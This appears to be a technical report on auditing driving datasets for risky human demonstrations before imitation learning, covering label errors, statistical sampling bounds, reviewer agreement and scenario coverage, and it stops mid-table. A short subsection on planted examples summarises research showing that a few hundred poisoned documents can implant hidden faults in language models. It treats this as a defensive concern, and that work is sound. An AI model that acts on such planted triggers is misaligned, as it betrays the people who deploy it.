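for every recorded pair (*x̂*, *â*): if *φ*(*x̂*), then *ψ*(*â*).

If the labels omit the fast car in the left lane, *φ*(*x̂*) is false and the clip passes, even if the driver moved over recklessly. A car that exists only in the labels can cause a harmless clip to be flagged, but a reviewer who watches the video will probably notice the mistake. Omissions are worse, because nobody reviews a clip that passed. A developer can catch some of them by adding a third verdict, "unknown", for clips in which the recording doesn't show whether the lane was empty, for example because a lorry blocked the view.

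### From sensor data to a verdict

Cars record their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. People or software draw a box around each road user in these recordings, link each object's boxes over time into a track, and calculate the object's speed from its change in position. For nuPlan, a dataset of about 1,300 hours of driving in four cities, software produced both the object tracks and the traffic-light states, according to *PC-Diffuser* (2026). A red-light check on nuPlan therefore compares the driver's action with a program's estimate of the light's colour.

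The data predicates run on this reconstruction, as do checks that the reconstruction itself makes sense. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry to a driving challenge, describes removing clips with inconsistent map geometry or object boxes that no camera frame supported. *FeaXDrive2* (2026) tests recorded trajectories with vehicles of several sizes and rejects a recording if a larger vehicle would have been safe where a smaller one would not. That result should be impossible if the smaller vehicle fits inside the larger one's outline, so it points to an error in the data or the test.

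Rules find only the kinds of risky driving that somebody has formally defined. To find others, a developer can use a classifier trained on clips that people have judged, or a vision-language model. The latter learns from images paired with text and can retrieve clips that match a description such as "cyclist squeezed against the kerb". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a pipeline that selects scenes by combining image-text matching with map data, and an automatic check that uses similar models to catch labelling mistakes. Both tasks are easier than judging whether a driver left enough room. Until someone measures how often such a model overlooks risky driving, it seems reasonable to use it to add clips to the review queue but not to clear clips as safe.

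Human review is expensive, so the order in which people see the clips matters. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a tool that ranks suspected labelling errors for expert auditors. Fixy learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each type of object, and looks for objects that a detector consistently detected but human labellers left out. In one 15-second scene that the researchers audited exhaustively, the labellers had missed 24 objects, and 18 of them were among Fixy's ten highest-ranked suspected errors for each type of object. On a public dataset from Lyft, 69% of its top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for handwritten checks.

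Fixy finds missing labels, but a developer could divide the work the same way for clips of risky driving, with software ranking the clips and people deciding which to remove. People also make mistakes. For example, Fixy found a motorcycle close to the recording car that the organisation's first internal audit had missed, probably because the motorcycle was visible only briefly.

### Is the driver wrong, or the label?

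A failed check can mean that the driver made a mistake or that the data is wrong, and benchmark developers tend to assume the second. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used planning benchmark and describes removing scenes in which the human driver's trajectory scores below 0.8, as part of a filter against trivial scenes and "significant annotation errors". *MORE* (2026) gives the score as

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

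Each term lies between 0 and 1. NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress along the route, TTC for keeping time to collision above a threshold, and C for comfort. A trajectory that is perfect except for a zero on TTC scores 7/12, or 0.58, and fails the cut-off. One that is perfect except for a zero on comfort scores 0.83 and passes, even though the driver may have braked very hard. A safe driver who makes less than 52% of the reference progress fails, so the cut-off would remove some very cautious driving along with risky driving.

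The benchmark's second version relies even more on the human driver's behaviour, dropping the penalty for breaking a criterion if the human broke the same one in that scene. This makes sense for a benchmark, which shouldn't penalise a planner for a fault in the map. But using the same rule in an audit for risky driving would mean assuming that the human drove safely, which is what the audit is supposed to test. AXE also treats the labels as unreliable in recordings where the car left the annotated drivable area. Some of those cars may really have driven off the road, and only someone watching the video could tell.

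### What to do with a clip that fails

Deleting the clip is the simplest option and clearly satisfies the guarantee. But if the driver tailgates for one second of a 20-second clip, for example, the other 19 seconds are lost too.

Cutting out the bad stretch keeps most of the clip, but the developer has to decide where the mistake began. A driver who follows too closely at second 10 may have failed to slow down at second 6, before any measure crossed its threshold. The part after the cut also begins in a situation the driver's mistake created, such as being 8 m behind a lorry. Dropping back from there may be a good action to copy.

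A developer can also keep the situation and replace the risky action, rather than delete the whole example. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) does something similar, adding 256 high-scoring alternative trajectories to the human one in each of 103,263 scenes. Nobody drove the alternatives, so the method evaluates them against recorded traffic, which reacted to what the real driver did. If a car braked because the driver cut in, it still brakes when the replacement trajectory stays in lane. The method also relies on the human trajectory alone when no alternative passes its screening, so a developer who wanted to guarantee sanitised data would have to delete those scenes if the human action was risky.

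Lowering a clip's weight is a milder option. Training then minimises

*w*₁·ℓ(*F*(*x*₁), *a*₁) + … + *w*ₙ·ℓ(*F*(*x*ₙ), *a*ₙ),

where ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the driver's action and *w*ᵢ is the weight of example *i*. A weight of zero is the same as deletion. With any larger weight, the developer has still used the risky example for training, so the guarantee fails. Lower weights also work only where better examples compete. If every recorded driver rolled through a certain kind of junction, halving the weight of all those clips would leave nothing in the data to teach the network to stop there.

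Excluding all of a driver's clips can remove carelessness that no measure detects, such as looking at a phone on an empty road. To do this, the developer must know who was driving, which is possible for a company's own fleet but rarely for other cars in the recording. Exclusion should depend on the driver's rate of violations, because anyone who drives enough will commit one. A driver who breaks a rule in 1% of clips has a 99% chance of at least one violation in 500 clips. Some methods instead keep unsafe demonstrations and train the policy to avoid the failures in them, as *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) proposes.

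### Recording which clips trained which model

A verdict applies to one version of the clip, its labels and the rules. If someone corrects a bounding box or raises the time-to-collision threshold from 2 s to 2.5 s, a clip that passed may fail. The developer therefore needs to record the source of each clip, the versions of its labels and rules, the verdict, and any decision by a reviewer. For each trained model, the developer also needs the exact list of clips and their weights. If an auditor later finds a bad clip, these records show which models were trained on it.

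*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* calls for tracing each dataset requirement to the work that implements and checks it, so that developers can analyse the effect of a change. Changes are frequent because developers routinely send a deployed system's errors for relabelling and retrain the network. Kang and colleagues also cite liability after an accident as a reason to keep the data in order.

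NAVSIM shows that a dataset may not match its documented filtering rule. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) rescored all 103,288 human trajectories in the benchmark's training set and found 34 below the documented cut-off of 0.8 with the most lenient way of calculating the score, and 364 with another. The extra 330 failed only because of slow progress. The trajectories below the cut-off make up at most 0.35% of the data, and the original paper allowed for adjusting the thresholds to reach a desired dataset size. But the filter that users download is a list of scene identifiers with no scores or threshold, so they can't tell from it whether somebody adjusted the threshold, the scoring code changed, or the filtering missed these scenes.

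Listing exclusions by reason makes a filter easier to audit. *FeaXDrive2* reports excluding 2,431 of 85,109 NAVSIM training scenes, 25 of them because the human demonstration failed a safety filter. Without this breakdown, a reader might take all 2,431 for dangerous human driving. The filter seems to have covered only scenes selected for collisions or near-collisions, so 25 is not a count of all the risky driving in the dataset.

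### How good are the labels?

Several groups have measured labelling errors in public driving datasets by relabelling them or checking them by hand. Kang and colleagues searched 46 Lyft scenes that a commercial vendor had labelled and found errors in 32. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 m of the recording car. Some of the errors may reflect Lyft's labelling conventions, since *ST3D* (2021) reports that Lyft's labels often leave out objects at the sides of the road. A data predicate treats the space an unlabelled object occupies as empty, whatever the reason for the omission.

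In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had several people mark and classify every visible object in two street datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes. Experts then reviewed samples of the images and estimated that the original labels omitted 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure includes regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked "don't care". A stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high that the new annotators classified with high agreement. On that count, the missing objects amount to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. The stricter figures are more relevant to a lane-change check, because a car close enough to matter usually appears large in the image.

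Boxes can also be in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) recalculated box positions to fit both the lidar points and a physically possible path. The original boxes were up to 2.5 m away from the corrected ones.

| Dataset | Error measured | Result | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
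| Lyft Level 5 | Scenes with labelling errors | 32 of 46 | Researchers planned to publish the errors |
| KITTI | Missing objects, all / strict | 41.5% / 2.4% | New labels, public release announced |
| Cityscapes | Missing objects, all / strict | 11.1% / 3.6% | New labels, public release announced |
| Argoverse 2 | Box position, along / across travel | 1.36 m / 0.55 m | Ten sequences corrected |
| MAN TruckScenes | Box position, along / across travel | 2.54 m / 1.19 m | Ten sequences corrected |

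The position figures are three standard deviations, so most errors are smaller. The Argoverse 2 sequences were the ten with the fastest traffic, and errors tend to grow with speed. Experts estimated that even the corrected labels omit 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

If labellers miss 3.6% of cars beside a lane-changing driver, the same rate as for other large objects, roughly 36 of every 1,000 unsafe lane changes would go undetected. This assumes the car stays unlabelled throughout the manoeuvre, which seems likely. Kang and colleagues found only one case of a single box missing from an otherwise labelled track. Labellers tended to miss an object for as long as it was in view, so comparing neighbouring frames would not reveal the error.

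### A half-metre error that changes the verdict

A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and in that time a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m. The dataset gives all the boxes from one scan the same time stamp, but Justo Miro and colleagues found boxes that annotators had apparently fitted to lidar points captured tens of milliseconds earlier or later. At 30 m/s, an offset of 17 milliseconds puts the box half a metre from where the car was at the stamped time.

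Suppose the recorded car travels at 25 m/s and moves left at 1 m/s, while a car behind it in the left lane travels at 30 m/s. The true gap is 9.8 m and the rear car is closing at 5 m/s, so its TTC is 9.8 / 5 = 1.96 s. This is below the 2 s threshold, so *φ* is true. The leftward velocity of 1 m/s breaks *ψ*, so the clip should fail. But if the rear car's box is half a metre too far back, the recorded gap is 10.3 m and the TTC is 2.06 s, so *φ* is false and the clip passes.

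The manoeuvre is about equally dangerous at either value, so a few such errors may have little effect on what the network learns, but they make the guarantee false as stated. A developer can add a margin to the threshold. Allowing for the 1.36 m spread in Argoverse 2 would mean flagging every gap below 11.36 m instead of 10 m, which would leave reviewers with more harmless clips to check.

The errors don't necessarily average out. In MAN TruckScenes, the boxes tend to be behind the vehicles' true positions, so cars approaching from the rear look further away than they were. In Argoverse 2, the boxes tend to be too far forward, so the car in front looks further away and some tailgating may go undetected.

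Software calculates speed from successive box positions, so a constant offset cancels out, but a varying one causes errors. If one box is half a metre too far back and the next, a tenth of a second later, is half a metre too far forward, the calculated speed is 10 m/s too high. Smoothing the track over time reduces such jumps, but it can also hide brief hard braking.

Better bounding boxes would not help with a cyclist hidden behind a parked van. If the sensors never detected the cyclist, there is nothing to label, and a clip of a driver going past the van at full speed will pass the checks. Better boxes also would not help with a clip that starts too late to show the mistake, like the pallet clip if the driver had been tailgating beforehand. Developers can reduce the second problem by running the checks on the continuous recording before dividing it into clips, and attaching earlier violations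 to the clips that follow.

### Does filtering produce a better driver?

Published experiments that train the same driving policy with and without its risky clips appear to be scarce. In the closest comparison here, *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) instead added data from drivers whom nobody had screened for safety. They trained the PLUTO planner on the nuPlan dataset, first on the recording car's trajectories and then with trajectories of nearby vehicles added, at most one per scenario, favouring vehicles that turned a lot. They discarded vehicles that were more than 50 m away, outside the drivable area or not continuously visible, but none for dangerous driving.

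They tested the policies in simulation on a set of difficult scenarios, where 100 is the best score:

| Training scenarios | Overall score, original → with added drivers | Collision score, original → with added drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 → 60.3 | 83.0 → 82.8 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 → 72.2 | 83.9 → 91.3 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 → 77.4 | 91.2 → 93.8 |

With 10,000 or more scenarios, the policy avoided at-fault collisions more often after learning from unscreened drivers. Risky examples could still be harmful, because the added trajectories also brought more data and more varied manoeuvres, which may have outweighed any bad habits. PLUTO also has a rule-based stage that simulates the network's proposed trajectories and considers time to collision when choosing one, so it could reject a dangerous learned manoeuvre. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added drivers may have been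 unsafe, and suggest using temporal logic to filter them out in future work.

How the extra data was selected mattered most when there was little of it. With 1,000 scenarios, choosing the added vehicles at random reduced the overall score from 58.6 to 49.6. Sonmez and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Bronstein and colleagues, in which a planner trained on a tenth of a dataset performed as well as one trained on all of it and had significantly fewer collisions. However, Bronstein and colleagues selected scenarios by predicted difficulty rather than by safe driving.

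A direct test would need three versions of the dataset: the original, the filtered one, and one with the same number of clips deleted at random. Without the third, nobody could separate the effect of removing risky driving from the effect of having less data. Work on robot arms comes close to this design. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranked demonstrations by several quality measures, removed the lowest-ranked half under each measure, and trained policies with the same architecture and settings on the rest.

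Filtering can also leave too few examples to learn from. In *DexDICE* (2026), which compares imitation-learning methods on six tasks, the filtering-based methods stopped improving or got worse when they had only a few high-performing demonstrations. A developer who kept only examples of drivers stopping fully at stop signs could face the same problem.

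## How sure can an audit be that none are left?

A developer who tests every clip against a written rule can be certain only about the recorded values, and label errors let some risky clips through. To estimate how many remain, people have to watch a random sample. If they find no risky clips, the share still in the dataset (the residual rate) is probably below a limit that depends on the sample size. Showing that the rate is zero would take a review of almost the whole dataset.

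### An exhaustive check and a random sample

Repeating an exhaustive check gives the same result, so only more accurate data would add confidence. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), many datasets are good enough for studying ordinary encounters between road users, but far fewer have the precise, continuous trajectories that credible near-miss labels require. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, cites a comparison of automatically derived measures in which post-encroachment time (PET) was generally more robust than time-to-collision (TTC). Both were less reliable than when computed from ground-truth trajectories.

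A random sample can reveal errors in the labels, provided that the reviewers watch the video. Suppose they watch *n* clips and find nothing risky. If a share *p* of the dataset is risky, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor rejects every value of *p* for which that chance is 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is

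*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

An auditor who checks 3,000 clips and finds nothing can state with 95% confidence that the residual rate is below 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clips. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, at most 5% of such audits would find nothing.

If the reviewers do find risky clips, the auditor can use the Clopper–Pearson interval. For *k* findings, its one-sided upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of finding *k* or fewer is exactly 5%. With *k* = 0 this is the bound above. Each finding increases the number of clips that the reviewers must watch to show a rate below 1 in 10,000:

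| Risky clips found | Clips reviewed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

The auditor has to choose a row of the table before the review starts. Moving down a row after each finding gives the auditor several chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

### An audit of ten million clips

Suppose a developer has 10 million clips, of which 1% are risky. A filter catches 98% of the risky clips and wrongly removes 3% of the others.

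| | Risky | Not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Removed | 98,000 | 297,000 | 395,000 |
| Kept | 2,000 | 9,603,000 | 9,605,000 |

The residual rate is 2,000 / 9,605,000, or 0.021%, which is about one clip in 4,800. Three-quarters of the removed clips were harmless.

The developer doesn't know these numbers and wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If each clip lasts 20 seconds, watching 30,000 of them takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. The reviewers would find about six risky clips on average, and the chance of finding none is 0.2%. With six findings, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate runs from 0.007% to 0.044%, so the developer would estimate that between 700 and 4,200 risky clips remain.

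This dataset's rate really is above the limit, so a larger sample would not help it pass. The filter would have to catch more than 99% of the risky clips instead of 98%. The developer needs a different filter or better labels, because running the same filter again would just pass the 2,000 remaining clips again.

A dataset with a rate of risky clips just under the limit of 1 in 10,000 would still fail the zero-finding audit about 95% of the time. If the filter left 96 risky clips, the dataset would have a 74% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, the filter could leave at most about 34 of the original 100,000.

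Even after passing an audit, the dataset could still contain about 960 risky clips, or 1 in 10,000 of its 9.6 million. The guarantee Cheng and colleagues proposed allows none. If a single risky clip remained, a sample would have to include 95% of the dataset, or 9.1 million clips, to have a 95% chance of including it. For a dataset this large, sampling can't practically support the guarantee as they worded it.

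### Overlooked clips, whole drives and rare situations

Reviewers will overlook some of the risky clips they watch. If they miss 20%, they find risky clips at a rate of 0.8*p*, and the sample has to grow to 3 / (0.8 × 0.0001) = 37,500 clips. A developer can estimate the miss rate by mixing in clips that the filter removed, without telling the reviewers which ones. This test probably underestimates the miss rate, because the risky driving that the filter removed tends to be more obvious than the risky driving that it passed.

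Another option is to have three people watch every clip. If each person misses 20% of risky clips independently of the others, all three miss only 0.8%, but the audit takes about 90,000 viewings instead of 37,500. Neither approach can find a hazard that the video doesn't show.

False alarms can also make a clean dataset fail the audit. If a reviewer wrongly flags one harmless clip in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would produce three false findings on average, and a clean dataset would pass only 5% of the time. Someone therefore has to check the findings, under rules that don't make it easy to dismiss the real ones.

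The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws clips one at a time from the whole dataset. Watching complete drives would be more convenient but less reliable, because risky driving is concentrated in some drivers. NHTSA reported that 7% of drivers in the 100-Car Study had no crashes, near-crashes or incidents, while the worst 7% each had at least three crashes or minor collisions within 12 months.

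Suppose that every drive in the filtered dataset consists of 100 clips, and that all 2,000 risky clips come from 100 drives. Reviewers who watch 300 complete drives also see 30,000 clips, but they have a 73% chance of missing all the risky ones, compared with 0.2% when clips are drawn individually. Drawing clips individually solves the problem for this dataset, but the result can't be assumed to hold for next month's recordings, which may come from different drivers.

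A random sample also contains few unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for situations such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. Software selected 0.1% of the mileage, and human reviewers kept 30% of that, leaving about 0.03%. If the same share of the filtered clips were unusual, the dataset would have about 2,900 unusual clips, and a sample of 30,000 would contain about nine. Finding nothing wrong in those nine would rule out only residual rates above 28% among unusual clips.

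If 500 of the 2,000 remaining risky clips were among these 2,900 examples of unusual situations, 17% of the examples would be risky, compared with 0.021% of the whole dataset. It would be better to review all 2,900. With software as selective as Waymo's, reviewers would have to check about 9,600 candidates to find them, which is less work than reviewing the main sample. They would still miss any unusual situations that the software did not select.

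### How far do people agree about risky driving?

SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, called for explicit scoring rules because observers can't see danger directly and have to interpret the situation. Reviewers tend to agree less when a question needs more interpretation. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people rated driving scenes and reached a κ of 0.927 on whether there was a stop sign, 0.688 on traffic density and only 0.325 on visibility. The low agreement on visibility matters for clips like the one of the blind junction, where the verdict depends on it.

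People asked to judge danger directly have reached moderate to substantial agreement. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a planner's trajectory added a threat compared with the one an expert had driven. The three annotators from the research team agreed in 79% of scenes (κ = 0.71), not counting scenes marked "unsure". Annotators from outside the team were less consistent because they struggled to reconstruct the motion from a projected path. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, three trained raters judged how well drivers took over from an automated system. Their average κ was 0.67, but their scores differed by more than three points in 6 of 66 cases.

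The result also depends on what the reviewers can see. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) reports that three people who rated activations of an automatic emergency braking system gave identical ratings in just over two-thirds of cases. They watched overhead replays of bounding boxes without camera footage, which the paper gives as one likely reason for the disagreement. If an audit used such replays, any car missing from the labels would also be missing from the replay.

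Agreement figures don't convert directly into miss rates. Two reviewers who called every clip safe would agree completely and find nothing. *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During "Blue-light" Driving* (Prohn and Herbig, 2023) comes closer to measuring misses. Three raters looked for critical situations in 62 minutes of ambulance driving with lights and sirens. Of the situations that anyone recorded, all three raters recorded 54.4% and two recorded another 19.8%. On average, each rater recorded about 76%, so a miss rate of 20% is plausible, although many of the differences arose because some raters recorded one long overtaking manoeuvre as several short ones. After the researchers refined the instructions, two raters agreed on 88.2% of the situations in a later set of videos.

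The ambulance raters had a critical situation to record about every 33 seconds. A reviewer auditing the ten million clips would watch nearly 27 hours of video for each risky clip, and would find it hard to stay as attentive for that long.

Existing quality scores are a poor substitute for a review. Waymo's raters start each trajectory at 10 points and deduct two for a safety infraction. A trajectory with one infraction can therefore still score 8, above the 6 that Waymo treats as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. Sun and colleagues compared their own labels with a score that measures how closely a planner's trajectory matches the ones Waymo's raters scored. By their labels, 40% of trajectories in the highest-scoring group still added a threat.

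An off-the-shelf AI model would be even worse as the only reviewer. Sun and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.4-Mini on scenes their annotators had labelled, and it detected 8% of the added threats. At that rate, an audit that found no threats would have to cover 375,000 clips to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contain one. A small model they fine-tuned on the human labels detected every threat in its test set, but a quarter of its alarms were false, and the test set contained only a tenth of the labelled scenes.

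### Planted examples

The bound on the residual rate is useful against ordinary carelessness, because one more or one fewer risky clip makes little difference. It is of little use against examples that somebody has planted to give the trained network a hidden fault. An attacker needs a certain number of examples, which may be a tiny share of a large dataset, and can choose ones that look harmless to a reviewer.

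In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning on language models of four sizes. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden fault, while 100 were not. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, notes that these were simple faults with low stakes. The result doesn't show how many clips it would take to corrupt a driving policy.

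If the number were also 250, though, a sample of 30,000 clips from the filtered dataset would have a 46% chance of missing all of them. A 95% chance of drawing at least one would require about 115,000 clips, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. A passed audit allows for 960 risky clips, nearly four times as many as 250.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* planted examples in a dataset of size *N*. For 9.6 million clips, that limit is on the order of 1,000 planted clips if the learner needs 10,000 examples, but only about ten if it needs a million. Behaviour that is hard to learn would therefore be easier to corrupt. The conjecture allows larger datasets to tolerate more planted examples. This is compatible with the constant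 number that Souly and colleagues found, because the conjecture describes the best possible defence and they measured ordinary training.

Controlling who can add or change clips and labels seems more useful against planted data than enlarging the sample. Records of each clip's source would also let a developer withdraw everything from a supplier who turned out to be untrustworthy.

### What residual rate would be acceptable?

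The limit of 1 in 10,000 is a round number, and a developer would need a reason to choose it over 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. If a policy makes risky manoeuvres exactly as often as they occur in its training data, then with 20-second clips, a policy trained on the original dataset would make one every 33 minutes. After filtering, it would make one about every 27 hours, and at the audit limit one every 56 hours. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the manoeuvre, since following too closely for a second is much less serious than entering a blind junction at full speed. The assumption that the policy matches the rate in its data is also crude, because a network may not reproduce a rare action when most drivers did something else in the same situation, or may reproduce it consistently if most clips of a rare situation show it.

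To base a limit on safety, a developer would have to know how the residual rate affects the policy's manoeuvres, and how those manoeuvres affect the number of crashes. Research on human driving bears on the second question. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that algorithms screened 5,512,900 trip files from a large US study, and manual validation then identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. NHTSA examined when crashes and near-crashes can be combined without biasing estimates of risk. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* rated 2,000 of the SHRP 2 near-crashes by severity to test how well they can stand in for crashes, and *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* suggests that severe ones may do so better than mild ones. This is a reason for an audit to record how serious each finding is, as well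 as how many there are.

These studies concern people's driving and don't connect the share of risky clips in a training set with the crashes of a car trained on it. Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022) come closer in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, which investigates how the amount of training data affects a learned policy's driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. A similar experiment could keep the amount of data and the mix of situations fixed and vary the residual rate, for example from 1% to 0.1%, 0.02% and zero. Counting risky manoeuvres and collisions in the same simulated scenarios would show whether reducing the rate from 0.02% to 0.01% measurably changes the driving. The result would apply only to that policy and those scenarios, and simulated collisions are not real crashes, but it would give a developer some basis for choosing a limit.

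## Does the data cover the situations the car will meet?

A dataset without risky driving may still lack situations that the car will meet, such as snow. To check for gaps, developers divide the operational design domain (ODD) into attributes such as weather and traffic, and count how many combinations of their values appear in the clips. This coverage figure helps them find missing situations, but there is little evidence that raising it makes a learned policy safer.

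### Why there is no natural end point

A developer can look for bad examples by checking the clips one at a time, but checking coverage means looking for situations that are missing from the data. Deleting any clip, even a bad one, may reduce coverage. *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, asks for sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined environment. But *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that it is impossible to list every conceivable driving situation.

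Developers therefore group situations and assume that those in a group are alike. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, give the example of experts who group all sunny images of straight roads because they expect a vehicle detector to work on all of them. Then, on a sunny, straight road covered with snow, a test car's detector misses a white vehicle. The experts have to split the group or add an attribute for snow. Some of the new combinations will have no examples, so a dataset that had full coverage will lose it. Cheng and Yan show that if only pairs of values have to be covered, the number of extra tests needed after such a change grows at most in proportion to the number of attributes. This keeps each change manageable, but developers cannot know whether they will have to make more.

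### Counting pairs instead of full combinations

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents a domain as a set of attributes, each with its possible values. A situation is then a list with one value per attribute, such as (rain, night, motorway, dense traffic). Ten attributes with three values each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations, and real systems may have far more attributes.

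Even very large datasets have few examples of most full combinations of conditions and maneuvers. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes 8,192 hours of driving, of which about 4% was on rural roads, 9% at night and 5% on snow or ice. Lane changes made up 3%. If these shares were independent, the dataset would contain about 12 hours of lane changes on snow or ice, with less than three minutes of that on rural roads at night.

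Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, deal with this by looking at only *k* attributes at a time. With *k* = 2, ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 405 pairs of values to cover instead of 59,049 full combinations. Their measure, *k*-projection coverage, can be written as

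coverage = Σ min(*c*(*s*), *w*(*s*)) / Σ *w*(*s*).

Both sums run over every possible combination *s* of values for *k* different attributes. The dataset has *c*(*s*) clips that show *s* and needs *w*(*s*). Experts give each value a weight, and *w*(*s*) is normally the product of the weights in the combination. If snow has weight 3 and dense traffic has weight 2, the dataset needs six clips of dense traffic in snow. If every weight is 1, coverage is the share of combinations that appear at least once.

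The formula uses a minimum, so a thousand surplus clips of one combination can't make up for a missing clip of another. The sums leave out impossible combinations, such as driving in the second lane of a one-lane road.

### Four clips and sixteen pairs

Suppose that a developer lists three attributes: weather (dry, rain, snow), traffic (light, dense) and manoeuvre (keep lane, merge). There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 full combinations. The number of pairs is 6 for weather and traffic, 6 for weather and manoeuvre, and 4 for traffic and manoeuvre, or 16 in total. The dataset has four clips, and every weight is 1:

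| Clip | Weather | Traffic | Manoeuvre | New pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | light | keep lane | 3 |
| 2 | dry | dense | merge | 3 |
| 3 | rain | dense | keep lane | 3 |
| 4 | snow | light | keep lane | 2 |

Clip 4 adds only two pairs because clip 1 already shows lane keeping in light traffic. Coverage for *k* = 2 is therefore 11/16, or 69%. The best clip to add next would show a merge in light traffic and rain, which would cover three more pairs. A merge in dense traffic and snow would then cover the last two pairs.

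Those six clips give 100% pair coverage but include only half of the full combinations. For example, the dataset has clips of merging in rain, dense traffic in rain and merging into dense traffic, but none of merging into dense traffic in rain.

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents an open-source toolbox that automates this calculation. Its example describes six photographs of a German motorway by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface. The photographs cover 6 of 72 full combinations (8%), but 32 of 57 pairs (56%). The tool then suggests recording a cloudy night in the inner lane, on a dry road that bends to the right, which would cover seven more pairs. Audi used a proprietary version of the toolbox to assess the quality of a component for automated motorway manoeuvres.

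### What the percentage leaves out

The calculation includes only listed attributes. Suppose a dataset covers all 405 pairs of values for ten attributes with three values each, and the developer then adds road surface, with the values dry, wet and icy. This creates 90 new pairs. If every clip was recorded on a dry road, the clips cover 30 of them, and coverage falls from 100% to 435/495, or 88%. The dataset already lacked wet and icy roads, but the percentage didn't reflect this until the developer added road surface.

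Coverage is also a poor measure of how often a combination occurs, in the data or on the road. Once a combination has the required number of clips, adding more doesn't change the coverage. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that data for evaluating a system's performance in operation represent conditions in the proportions expected there. A dataset can have full pair coverage and still be far from those proportions. Training data may even sensibly depart from them, as Salay and Czarnecki's call for more data on dangerous inputs implies.

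The formula also does not account for what the driver did. A clip of a driver forcing their way into a gap counts as a merge in dense traffic, just as a careful merge does. A developer who calculates coverage before filtering may therefore count clips that will not be used for training.

Wrong labels can also raise the coverage figure. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that every example carries labels for the listed conditions. If labelling software marks wet asphalt as ice, the dataset appears to cover icy roads. Even with correct labels, situations that share a combination of conditions may differ in ways that matter. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) use the term "uniformity hypothesis" for the assumption that they don't.

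### How filtering damages coverage

Risky clips are unlikely to be spread evenly over a dataset. Gaps are smaller in dense traffic, merging requires a driver to enter one, and stopping takes longer on a slippery road. Suppose that a dataset of 100,000 clips uses the three attributes above, and that a filter removes 1% of it:

| Situation | Before | Removed | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
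| Merge, dense traffic, dry | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
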